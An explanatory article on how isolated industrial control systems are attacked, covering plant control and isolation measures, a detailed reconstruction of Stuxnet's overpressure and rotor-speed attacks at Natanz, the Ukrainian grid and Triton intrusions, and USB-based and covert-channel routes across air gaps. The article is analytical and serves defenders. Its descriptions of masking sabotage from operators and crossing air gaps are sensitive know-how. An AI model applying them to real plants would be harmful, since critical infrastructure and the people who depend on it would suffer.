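# Cyberattacks on isolated industrial control systems and the limits of physical closure

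## How industrial plants are controlled and isolated

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks and instruments that runs a physical operation such as a power grid, a refinery or a chemical plant. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) write in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that early control systems had little in common with office computers. The early systems used specialised hardware and their own protocols, and they were isolated from outside networks. Many plants keep some of that isolation today, and their operators rely on it for protection.

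Four attacks are relevant to how well isolation protects industrial control systems. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, interfered with uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Intruders cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, and a second attack hit the Ukrainian grid a year later. In 2017, investigators found software now known as Triton in the safety equipment of a Saudi refinery. Understanding these attacks requires some knowledge of how a plant works.

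### From the sensor to the control room

In a vessel where gas must stay near a fixed pressure, a sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and a calibration setting turns the signal into a number. The number goes to a controller, often called a PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers in real time. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the pressure the engineers want, then calculates a correction and sends a command to a valve. If the pressure is too high, the valve opens slightly, gas escapes, the sensor registers the lower pressure, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes.

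The controller runs without a person and has no screen or keyboard. Operators monitor and command the process from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. A SCADA server polls the controllers at intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every sixty, and displays the values they return. It also sends them new set points.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis of Stuxnet, Langner (2013) stresses that SCADA is only the front end of a plant's control system, and that controllers operate the valves and motors. In the system that drove the centrifuges at Natanz, Langner explains, any SCADA display would have taken its rotor speeds from the controller's memory, which the controller's own program had to keep up to date. An operator of such a system sees the controller's record of the process, which matches the process itself when the plant is working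 properly.

Engineers write the controller's program on a computer called an engineering workstation and load it onto the controller from there. Langner describes the modern workstation as an ordinary Windows PC with the vendor's software on it. Laptops are popular because many controllers have no network connection, so an engineer has to plug in beside the machine. A programming mistake made on an engineering workstation can wreck equipment, whereas one in an office application may only crash the application. A deliberate change can also wreck equipment, which is why Langner calls these computers a prime target.

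Alongside the ordinary controls, a protection system acts only when a reading passes a limit, to prevent damage. On an electricity grid, protective relays disconnect part of the grid when they sense a dangerous current or voltage. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites typically have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which shuts the plant down before people or the surroundings come to harm. An SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves so that a failure in the ordinary controls does not disable it, and it acts without waiting for an operator's permission. In its reporting on Triton, E&E News compares the refinery's safety controllers to a household circuit breaker.

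Designers once kept the safety instrumented system (SIS) physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network link between them. Some newer designs let the two communicate so that operators can see the SIS's measurements. A modern SIS is also programmable, so it too has an engineering workstation.

### Physical closure

Plant designers try to achieve physical closure, which here means engineering an environment so that only the events they foresaw can occur in it. Fences, fixed pipework, locked cabinets and control programs that block certain commands all contribute.

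Limiting what a plant can do makes its behavior easier to check. For example, ten valves on a pipe, each either open or shut, allow 1,024 settings. If the control program never lets more than one valve be open at a time, only eleven settings remain, one with every valve shut and ten with a single valve open. An engineer can calculate what happens in each of the eleven, test each on the real pipe, and give the results to an inspector. Nobody could do this with much confidence for a process without such limits.

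Safety engineering depends on lists of this kind. A safety instrumented system (SIS) responds to previously identified hazards at preset thresholds, and must meet the international standard IEC 61511. Closure also helps with security. NIST describes traffic on control networks as more repeatable and predictable than office traffic, so unusual messages stand out. The machines also change so rarely that an operator can list the approved programs and block all others.

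In the ten-valve example, the other 1,013 settings remain physically possible. Only the program prevents them, so anyone who can rewrite it can make them available again, whereas a mechanical linkage that stopped a second valve from opening would still hold. A safety argument that covers only the eleven permitted settings therefore rests on a closure assumption, the premise that nothing outside the modelled events will act on the system. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what else could act on the system.

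### Random faults and adversaries

A random fault is a failure caused by wear, chance or weather. It does not depend on the plant's defences. Lightning, for example, is no more likely to strike a line that lacks protection. An adversary is a person, organisation or program that chooses its actions in response to the plant's design and defences, and it will pick one that the defences miss.

If a plant can fail in a thousand equally likely ways and its defences stop 999 of them, a random fault gets past the defences one time in a thousand. But an adversary who finds the remaining way, and can reach it, gets past them on every attempt. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore does not measure the risk from an adversary, and the failure-rate calculations behind many safety certificates have the same limitation.

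Finding the remaining way in can take a lot of work. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and a security training institute, concludes that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, more than any tool they used. They appear to have had access for more than six months before the outage. Defences that lengthen the search are worth having because they increase the effort an attack requires and give plant staff more time to notice it.

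The same study illustrates how attackers, unlike storms, adapt to a utility's defences. The attackers varied their methods to suit the defences of each of the three electricity companies they hit. For each step of the attack, the analysts recommend a countermeasure and describe what the attackers might do once it is in place. If a company adds a second login factor to its remote connections, for instance, the attackers may look for a connection that runs through a trusted supplier.

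Redundancy is the standard protection against wear, but it loses the most effectiveness when failures are deliberate. Two controllers that fail independently will seldom fail in the same hour, so a spare makes an outage much less likely. An identical spare adds little protection against an attacker who can load a bad program into one controller, since the attacker can load the same program into the spare. NIST therefore warns that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

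Plant engineers can find it hard to tell a cyberattack from a mechanical fault. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), engineers at the Saudi refinery blamed a first shutdown in June 2017 on a mechanical fault and restarted after a week, so the intruders had another two months in the network.

### Degrees of isolation

Closing a plant includes cutting it off from outside networks, which plants do to very different degrees. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, describes control systems as more interconnected than ever because companies want live data, early warning of breakdowns and remote maintenance. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner in that work, adds that many of these systems were designed for safety and reliability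 but not for cyber security.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. A remote attacker cannot log in, even with a stolen password, and malicious software that does get inside cannot receive new instructions over the network or send back what it finds. But an air gap does not block what people carry in, and without a network, programs and updates have to reach the machines on laptops and memory sticks.

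Some control systems shown as air-gapped on network diagrams still have outside connections. NIST mentions that remote sites often have a separate dial-up modem or other link for repairs, and NCSC points out that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's edge even if no diagram shows it.

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only. Plants commonly point it outwards, so that measurements and logs can leave but no command can come back along the same line. Because the restriction is physical, a careless change of settings cannot undo it, as it could with a firewall. A plant in trouble can also cut its other links and keep sending data through the diode to the people who need to monitor it. However, a diode guarantees only the direction of flow on its own line, so it does not stop harmful data brought in on a memory stick. NCSC stresses that a diode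 does not inspect what passes through it, so one that points inwards will deliver harmful data as readily as harmless data. The agency also advises against installing one diode in each direction and relying on software on the trusted side to deal with incoming data, since this restores the two-way traffic the hardware was meant to prevent.

Most plants whose operators call them isolated have less than full isolation. Their networks are segmented, which means that firewalls divide them but some limited connections to the outside remain. A firewall passes traffic that matches its rules and drops the rest. In the usual layered design, an office computer cannot connect directly to a controller. It can reach a buffer zone between the two networks, known as a demilitarised zone (DMZ), which holds copies of the plant's data for office use. If an engineer can log in from home through a virtual private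 network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the plant, a thief with the engineer's credentials can do the same, because the firewall's rules allow both connections.

An intruder who gets past the boundary may meet little resistance. NIST observes that conventional designs trust whoever is already inside, and a firewall between two zones does not restrict movement within either. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to service one machine and can reach all the others because the plant network is undivided. Firewall rules also vary in quality. NIST notes that some operators control outgoing traffic far less strictly than incoming traffic, even though an intruder's software needs an outgoing connection to contact the intruder.

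Grids and pipelines have a further problem because their equipment is spread over a whole region. Some operators connect the sites with leased private lines that carry no public traffic. NCSC rates private fibre as less exposed than the public internet, and equipment with no public address doesn't appear in the search tools that index industrial devices online. But the line still connects the sites, so an intruder at one end has a path towards the other. NIST describes a remote site where network equipment is protected by only a padlock and little surveillance. Anyone who gets past the padlock may be able to access the control network. Leased lines can connect segmented sites or sites with no outside connection, so you can learn little about how isolated a plant is from the fact that its network is private.

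### How isolated the four targets were

Only Natanz, of the four targets, was air-gapped, though loose accounts describe all four that way. The Natanz attack is therefore evidence about whether an air gap keeps out malware that people carry across it. The other three attacks are evidence about firewalls, remote logins and stolen passwords, and don't show whether a real air gap would have stopped them.

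The first version of Stuxnet needed someone to carry it into Natanz. Langner thinks it most likely arrived on a portable engineering computer or in an infected configuration file on a USB stick. A later version could copy itself and crossed air-gapped networks on removable drives (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*).

The Ukrainian electricity distributors attacked in 2015 had divided their networks into segments but kept connections between them. E-ISAC and SANS found that VPNs ran from the business network into the control network, apparently without a second login factor, and that the firewall permitted remote administration. The intruders could therefore use stolen passwords to cross from one network to the other. In 2016, intruders attacked a transmission substation outside Kyiv. They probably first entered the office network of Ukrenergo, the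 company that ran the substation, then used captured credentials to access the substation's control systems, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report*. MITRE ATT&CK's *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that they moved through VPN connections and through computers attached to two networks at once. Such a computer can connect the two networks even if a firewall separates them.

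The Saudi refinery is the most instructive of the segmented cases because its network layout looked right. Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News identify it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast, while Jeffries and colleagues hold that no third party has named the victim with confidence. Idaho National Laboratory reports that a firewall separated the office network from the plant network, but the DMZ between them was poorly configured and the intruders had compromised the VPN. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security firm Dragos, reports that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against best practice. Safety systems were once the one part of a plant that normally had an air gap.

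## Stuxnet at Natanz

The centrifuges at Natanz enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes Stuxnet mainly to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a military strike. The attribution draws on reporting by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter.

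Analysts have recovered versions of Stuxnet that attacked the centrifuges in two different ways. A version in circulation by 2007 raised the gas pressure inside them, and a version that appeared in 2009 changed how fast they spun.

### Three layers and a fragile rotor

Langner reconstructed both attacks by comparing the code with official photographs and Iranian television footage of the plant. He divides an attack that breaks machinery into three layers. Malicious software spreads through the IT layer, which consists of ordinary computers and networks. In the control system layer, the software manipulates the controllers without stopping them. The damage happens in the physical layer, which includes valves, motors and other equipment.

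Langner argues that attackers plan in the opposite direction from an infection, which travels from the computers to the machinery. They look first for something in the plant that breaks easily, then for the control system that runs it, and then for a way to reach that system. He expects later attackers to begin with a plant's own hazard studies, which its safety engineers also rely on.

The centrifuge rotors at Natanz, tall metal tubes that turned about a thousand times a second, broke easily. Iran's centrifuge model, the IR-1, was based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole and passed on. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, but it could build the machines faster than they crashed, so it accepted a steady loss.

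Centrifuges work in groups called cascades. During the years of the attack, each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages. Uranium hexafluoride gas entered at the tenth stage. Enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other.

Iran used what Langner calls the Cascade Protection System to keep a cascade running when some of its centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had three fast-acting valves. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, its valves closed and cut it off from the pipes, so staff could replace it while the others kept spinning. Closing off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess. Centrifuges run close to a vacuum and tolerate very little extra pressure. A moderate rise forces more gas into the machine and strains the rotor, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100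 millibar.

This protection system was in constant use, and Langner concludes that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without it. It was effective against random faults, since one broken rotor no longer stopped a cascade. But anyone who could reprogram its controllers could shut the valves on healthy centrifuges and keep the excess gas from escaping.

### How Stuxnet got in

The early version needed people to spread it. *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security firm Symantec, found that it copied itself only into project files, in which engineers keep a controller's program and settings. It infected these files on a computer's disk and on any removable drive plugged into the computer. Another computer became infected when an engineer opened one of those files in Siemens's engineering software. This version exploited no flaw in Windows, and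 to anti-virus software it looked much like a legitimate engineering package. Someone uploaded a copy to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but the anti-virus industry took more than five years to recognise what it was.

Journalists have since reported that an insider carried the early version into the plant. According to *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), the CIA and the Israeli agency Mossad asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied information the developers needed and later helped deliver the software. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* repeats one source's description of him as "the most important way of getting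 the virus into Natanz".

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a competing account in January 2024. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) summarises it as identifying the man as a Dutch engineer based in Dubai who installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. The equipment was supposedly a water pump, but SecurityWeek quotes Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), published on Zetter's news site Zero Day, still describes a Dutch mole installing the software in the autumn of 2007. The reports agree on a Dutch recruit and the year but disagree about who he was, and the 2019 account depends on unnamed intelligence sources.

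The 2009 version could spread without an insider. It copied itself across local networks and shared folders and onto USB sticks, and it could infect Windows computers that had no engineering software. It exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like trusted software. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct access to the plant's authorised staff, or that outside firms they could not reach had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack.

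Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traced where this version started. Each copy logged the computers it had passed through and the time of each infection. From 3,280 samples, the analysts reconstructed about 12,000 infections, all of which led back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, some more than once. In one case, a single USB stick infected three computers. The quickest infection came twelve hours after the attackers compiled the code.

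Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet Was First Aimed at Five Iranian Industrial Firms* lists the five, including makers of industrial automation systems and Kala Electric, a company said to manufacture Iran's centrifuges. According to Langner, such firms were useful to the attackers because contractors' computers were less well protected than the plant's. Contractors took their laptops and USB sticks inside and connected them to the plant's most critical systems with the guards' permission. They needed no malicious intent and probably didn't know what they were carrying.

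The same contractors probably took Stuxnet to the rest of the world. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner thinks contractors who worked at Natanz also connected their laptops at other clients' sites, where other contractors picked up Stuxnet. Some of those sites' networks had remote connections to offices abroad. He rules out the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller at Natanz and later went online, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code that infects computers.

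Stuxnet could work behind the plant's air gap without instructions from outside. According to Symantec, the developers expected the final computer to have no internet connection, so they built everything required for the sabotage into the software. Infected machines on the same network could also pass updates to one another, so one new copy on a USB stick could update the rest. This independence had a drawback for the attackers, who, according to Langner, had no technical means of calling off the attack once it had reached the controllers.

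### The overpressure attack

The early version targeted the Cascade Protection System, whose Siemens S7-417 controllers each ran the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code checked that it was in the right plant by comparing the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors with the layout it expected, down to the number of centrifuges in each stage. It then picked six cascades out of a possible 18.

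Once on a controller, the code placed itself between the legitimate program and the electrical signals from the plant. At first it passed every reading and command along unchanged, so the plant ran normally. It then waited for the cascades to settle, which could take a month. It proceeded only once the valves had stopped changing position and either at least one cascade had been running for more than 35 days or all of them had run for a combined 297 days.

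When those conditions held, the code recorded the plant's readings once a second for 21 seconds. It then played the recording in a loop to the legitimate program and the control room screens. The legitimate program kept calculating corrections, but it was using outdated pressure readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

Next, the code closed isolation valves to cut off every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, so gas could no longer leave the cascade at either end. In the stages between, it left all the centrifuges in the feed stage connected and cut off from half to five-sixths of those in each of the others. In total, it cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges, going by the figures in McDonald and colleagues' analysis. Gas continued to flow in through the feed, and the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges still connected.

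The exhaust valves should have released this gas. Each stage had its own small pressure controller, which read a sensor and opened the valve if the pressure was too high. The main controller did not operate the valves directly, so a false recording there would not have kept them shut. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the code de-calibrated the sensors instead. With false calibration settings, the pressure controller treated any signal as normal pressure and left its valve shut. The code did the same to the sensors at the feed and at both exits, which would otherwise have triggered an alarm and closed off the incoming gas.

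McDonald and colleagues disagree with Langner about how the attack ended. In their account, the code waited until the pressure near the feed stage was more than five times the expected value, or until a time limit of up to about two hours ran out. It then opened most of the valves that control flow into and out of the stages, held everything in place for several minutes, and reset itself for another round. Langner thinks the exhaust valves stayed closed throughout and the code stopped when the centrifuges showed enough strain, probably through their vibration sensors. Both accounts have the pressure building up behind closed valves while the operators were looking at old readings.

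The attack used valve positions that were routine at Natanz. Isolation valves closed every time a centrifuge failed, and exhaust valves normally stayed shut. The attack created a dangerous condition by closing the isolation valves on healthy centrifuges in several stages at once and then preventing the pressure relief that should have followed. As with the ten valves on a pipe, the equipment could always have entered that state, and only the control programs and settings prevented it.

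Secrecy did not protect the plant either. Langner reports that Iran concealed details of its controllers even from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), yet the attackers knew the system well enough to falsify the settings of 21 pressure controllers per cascade. The overpressure attack was tailored to a particular layout, so it would have been useless after Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

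### The rotor-speed attack

The 2009 version attacked the Centrifuge Drive System, which set the rotors' speed. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, managed the 164 motors of one cascade through frequency converters, which are power supplies whose output determines how fast a motor turns. The overpressure code was still in the package but no longer ran. Langner considers it careless to have left the code there, because it gave analysts their best evidence of Stuxnet's target.

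This code also checked its surroundings before acting. Symantec found that it checked for at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and for motors running within a certain range of speeds. It then monitored them for about 13 days.

According to Langner, the normal speed of an IR-1 was 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The code's first attack lasted fifteen minutes and commanded a rotor speed of 84,600 rpm, after which normal operation resumed. About 27 days later, a fifty-minute attack commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm, almost a standstill, and then speed back up. After another 27 days, the cycle repeated, starting with the high-speed attack.

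Spinning a rotor faster increases the pressure on its wall. Slowing it down is also dangerous, because the IR-1 runs above several critical speeds, and the rotor vibrates and can break each time it passes through one.

The rotors may never have reached the speeds in the code. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculate that at 84,600 rpm the rotor's wall would move at 443 metres a second, and its aluminium can withstand about 440 to 450. But the code told the Finnish converters to accelerate the rotors gradually. If the acceleration was steady, the rotors would have been at roughly 79,000 to 83,000 rpm when the fifteen minutes ended, though they might still have broken while passing through another critical speed. In the slow run, the rotors may have lost less than 12,000 rpm before it ended. Langner also doubts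 that the first fast run destroyed most of the machines, because the attackers would then have had little reason to program a different run for the following month.

Stuxnet used its 21-second recording only in the overpressure attack, and the technique would not have worked on the smaller controller. During the rotor-speed attack, the code suspended the legitimate program, so nothing updated the speeds in the controller's memory. A display would have kept showing the last values from before the attack, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation. Many retellings, including Aanonsen's from 2025, say that the operators watched recorded data while the rotors changed speed. Langner, who helped make the recording famous in a TED talk, calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

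Symantec's dossier does describe a kind of replay in this attack, though on a different machine, the Windows computer, where Stuxnet stored the converters' earlier frequencies and used altered files to feed them to Siemens's monitoring software. This would have mattered only if Natanz used that software for its drives, and Langner could not find it in any footage of the control rooms. On either account, the operators would have seen normal speeds, even though this attack did not loop sensor readings as the overpressure attack did.

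Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers. Symantec found that when someone used an infected workstation to read back a controller's program, the workstation returned a clean copy. In other respects, the 2009 version was easier to notice than its predecessor. Langner thinks that staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Engineers might also have noticed that the control program had stopped for up to an hour. It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz noticed either sign. VirusBlokAda, a small anti-virus company in Belarus, found the software in June 2010.

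### How much damage it did

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues proposed this as a possibility in December 2010, after Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009. In the worst-affected section, the IAEA found 11 of 18 cascades disconnected by February 2010. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that UN officials watched the dismantling through surveillance cameras over about six months, then saw hundreds of new machines arrive.

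Iran is known to have removed these machines, but the evidence that Stuxnet broke them is indirect. The timing fits the infections of June and July 2009, but those of 2010 came too late. The speeds that the code commands also match the IR-1. One is the machine's nominal speed, and the highest is close to the speed at which its rotor breaks. These matches are good evidence of the attackers' target, but they don't show how many controllers Stuxnet reached, and Langner says that no information on this is available. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the makes of frequency converter that the code checks for. They also considered whether the centrifuges came from a bad batch, but found it odd that such a batch would have run for so long before failing.

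Some of the thousand centrifuges would have broken without Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that IR-1s could fail at a rate of ten per cent a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 of them could lose as many as 430 in six months, so Stuxnet may have broken well under a thousand.

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said staff had caught the virus before it could do harm. Both had reason to play the attack down, and the IAEA's figures suggest more disruption than either described.

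Stuxnet's effect on enrichment is harder to find. Albright and colleagues note that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while it was removing the broken centrifuges. The Cato Institute reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet produced at best a temporary slow-down. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Tehran on balance.

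Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but *To Kill a Centrifuge* gives no calculation for that figure. The growth of the stockpile doesn't disprove the estimate, because Iran was expanding the plant throughout and might have produced more without the attack. In February 2011, Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the accumulation of enriched uranium. The institute added that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s, in which case each broken machine was harder to replace than the plant's quick recovery suggests.

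*Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that monthly output had grown to about 150 kilograms, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it than a year earlier. Lasting damage from Stuxnet could have contributed to this, but so could the age and poor design of the machines, so later performance does not settle how much harm the attack did. The evidence supports about as much as a slower expansion for some months in 2010, and two years is at the upper end of proposed estimates of the delay.

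### Why the attackers may have wanted slow damage

Langner thinks the attackers never meant to wreck the plant. If the overpressure attack had run until the gas turned solid, it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once. Instead, the code closely monitored the pressures and the state of the centrifuges and stopped early. He thinks the attack was meant to strain the rotors so they would break sooner, perhaps weeks after an attack ended. The rotor-speed attack left the Cascade Protection System working, so the plant could still isolate broken machines and release their gas. Disabling that system would have taken only a small piece of code that the attackers had already written.

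Langner gives two reasons why the attackers damaged centrifuges slowly instead of destroying them all at once. Iran's engineers would have investigated a sudden mass failure and found the cause fairly easily. Such a failure would also have gained the attackers little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a nuclear weapon. Langner estimates that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran no longer than the slow approach did.

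Slow damage could also be mistaken for the plant's usual problems. Operators at Natanz saw isolated centrifuges every day as grey dots among the green ones on their screens, and two are visible in a 2008 press photograph that Iran released. A few more failures each month would have looked like bad manufacturing or careless assembly. Langner expected the attackers to benefit as well from engineers wasting time hunting for faults that did not exist and losing faith in their own competence. According to Zero Day, the wider purpose was to gain time until Iran returned to negotiations.

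Other analysts' findings partly support this reading. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that the valve attack hit only six of 18 cascades and could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. But according to McDonald and colleagues, the code waited until the pressure reached five times its normal level, at which they expected significant damage and thought the gas might even solidify. If they are right, the early attack was less restrained than Langner believes. They also take the later change of method as a sign that the early attack had not fully achieved its goals.

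Langner has another explanation for the change. He speculates that new people took over the operation in 2009 and cared less about being discovered, perhaps because they were more interested in showing what such a weapon could do than in delaying Iran.

Stuxnet continued to affect Iranian engineers after its discovery. Zero Day reports that, once they knew about it, they lost confidence in the nuclear programme's computers and equipment and became suspicious when something went wrong.

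## Other routes across an isolation boundary

Contractors could carry Stuxnet into Natanz because the plant needed their work. Every industrial plant depends on people, equipment and data from outside, and attackers have used several of these routes to reach isolated or partly isolated systems.

### The traffic every plant needs

Engineers load a new program onto a controller when they add a pump or change a product. Vendors issue updates, some of which fix security flaws. Replacement controllers arrive with the manufacturer's software already installed. Sensors drift with age, so technicians recalibrate them, often with instruments they also use at other plants. Most plants don't employ specialists for all of this work, so they bring in contractors.

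Power plants also exchange data with the distribution system operator, the company that runs the local grid. The operator monitors the point where each generator joins the grid and sometimes sends commands to equipment there. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the substations linking wind and solar farms to the grid usually have no staff on site, so technicians manage them remotely. Dragos similarly says in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) that small energy sites need extensive remote connections for operation and maintenance. It adds that owners build these sites on tight budgets and that many are too small for security regulations to cover.

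A plant's managers can inspect or reduce this traffic, but if they stopped it for long, they would have to stop the plant too.

### Removable media

The Slovak security firm ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of programs that work together, such as one that infects USB drives and another that collects files. The 17 came from a 15-year period, and four of them became public in the first half of 2020. All used USB drives to move data in and out, and served some form of espionage. SecurityWeek adds that they ran only on Windows, and that ESET counted only malware that set up a hidden offline channel between an isolated network and the attacker.

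That definition favours espionage, which requires getting documents back out. Sabotage only requires getting code in, so the count may leave out sabotage tools that send nothing back. The count also covers only the frameworks that somebody discovered. The review is good evidence that USB drives can defeat an air gap, but it can't show how often attackers try this or succeed.

Analysts have found more such tools since. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes GoldenJackal's attacks on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group had attacked air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*.

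In December 2025, the security firm Zscaler discovered a set of tools that use a USB drive in place of a network connection to reach isolated computers. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes the tools to a group backed by North Korea. The attack begins when someone opens a malicious shortcut file on a computer with internet access. When a USB drive is plugged into that computer, one of the tools copies the attackers' commands into a hidden folder on the drive. If someone then plugs the drive into an infected isolated computer, the copy of the tool there carries out any commands addressed to that machine and saves the results in the folder. The attackers receive the results once the drive is back in an internet-connected computer.

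Another tool first infects the isolated computer. It hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts with the same names, so a person who tries to open a document installs the malware instead. Park explains what the tools can do but does not identify any isolated network that they entered.

ESET regards removing or disabling every USB port as the ultimate protection, but accepts that some organisations can't do this. It suggests that they keep working ports only on the computers that need them and clean each drive before use. In an air-gapped plant, the computers that need a port are likely to include the engineering workstations, from which an attacker can do the most damage.

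### Covert channels

Researchers have also used sound, heat, light and radio emissions to send data to and from isolated computers without a cable or a drive. For example, a program can make a processor run hotter and cooler in a pattern that a temperature sensor in a neighbouring computer can detect.

A covert channel only becomes useful after an attacker has put malware on the isolated computer by some other route, such as a USB drive or a supplier. The malware produces or interprets the signals, and the attacker also needs a device within range at the other end.

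Getting data out this way is also easier than sending commands in. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Jumping Airgaps with a Laser and a Scanner* (2017) lists heat and sound among the few ways to send commands in. Heat is slow, although one research team used a building's heating and ventilation system to deliver a command. Sound fails at some organisations because they ban speakers and microphones.

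Low data rates limit spies more than saboteurs. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file would take about three months to transmit, but a four-byte command to start an attack would take 32 seconds. A saboteur may not even need a channel, since Stuxnet ran at Natanz without instructions from outside.

None of the 17 frameworks in ESET's review depended on sound, heat or radio, and there is no well-documented case of an attacker using such a channel outside a laboratory. A successful attack of this kind might go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that none has occurred. But USB drives carry far more data and have worked repeatedly, which gives attackers little reason to use anything more difficult.

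### Suppliers and maintenance

An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach all of its customers through a product they already trust. In June 2017, the Sandworm group spread the destructive malware NotPetya by compromising M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. ESET describes Sandworm as aligned with Russia, and investigators commonly identify it as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

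M.E.Doc ran on office computers, so the case doesn't show that an attacker could reach an air-gapped controller this way. But plants accept software from suppliers for the same reason M.E.Doc's customers did. A plant that checks whether an update comes from its supplier will still install a harmful one if an attacker altered it before the supplier sent it.

Maintenance habits can also give an intruder with one stolen password access to many sites. CERT Polska had intelligence that energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across several facilities, which saves technicians time.

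### Forgotten and undeclared connections

Few published figures show how many plants have outside connections their operators have forgotten or never knew about, but malware statistics give an indirect indication. According to VPN Central's *Email-borne worm surge hit industrial control systems worldwide in late 2025*, the security firm Kaspersky blocked worms on 1.60 per cent of industrial control computers in the last quarter of 2025, 1.6 times the share in the previous quarter. Most of the rise came from one worm that spread through phishing emails. Kaspersky had not seen it on such computers the quarter before but then found it in every region of the world.

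A computer that controls machinery seldom needs email, but the worm must have reached these computers either through email or through other infected machines and drives. The figure covers only computers with Kaspersky's software and does not distinguish air-gapped networks from segmented ones, so it cannot be used to estimate how many isolated plants have a hidden connection.

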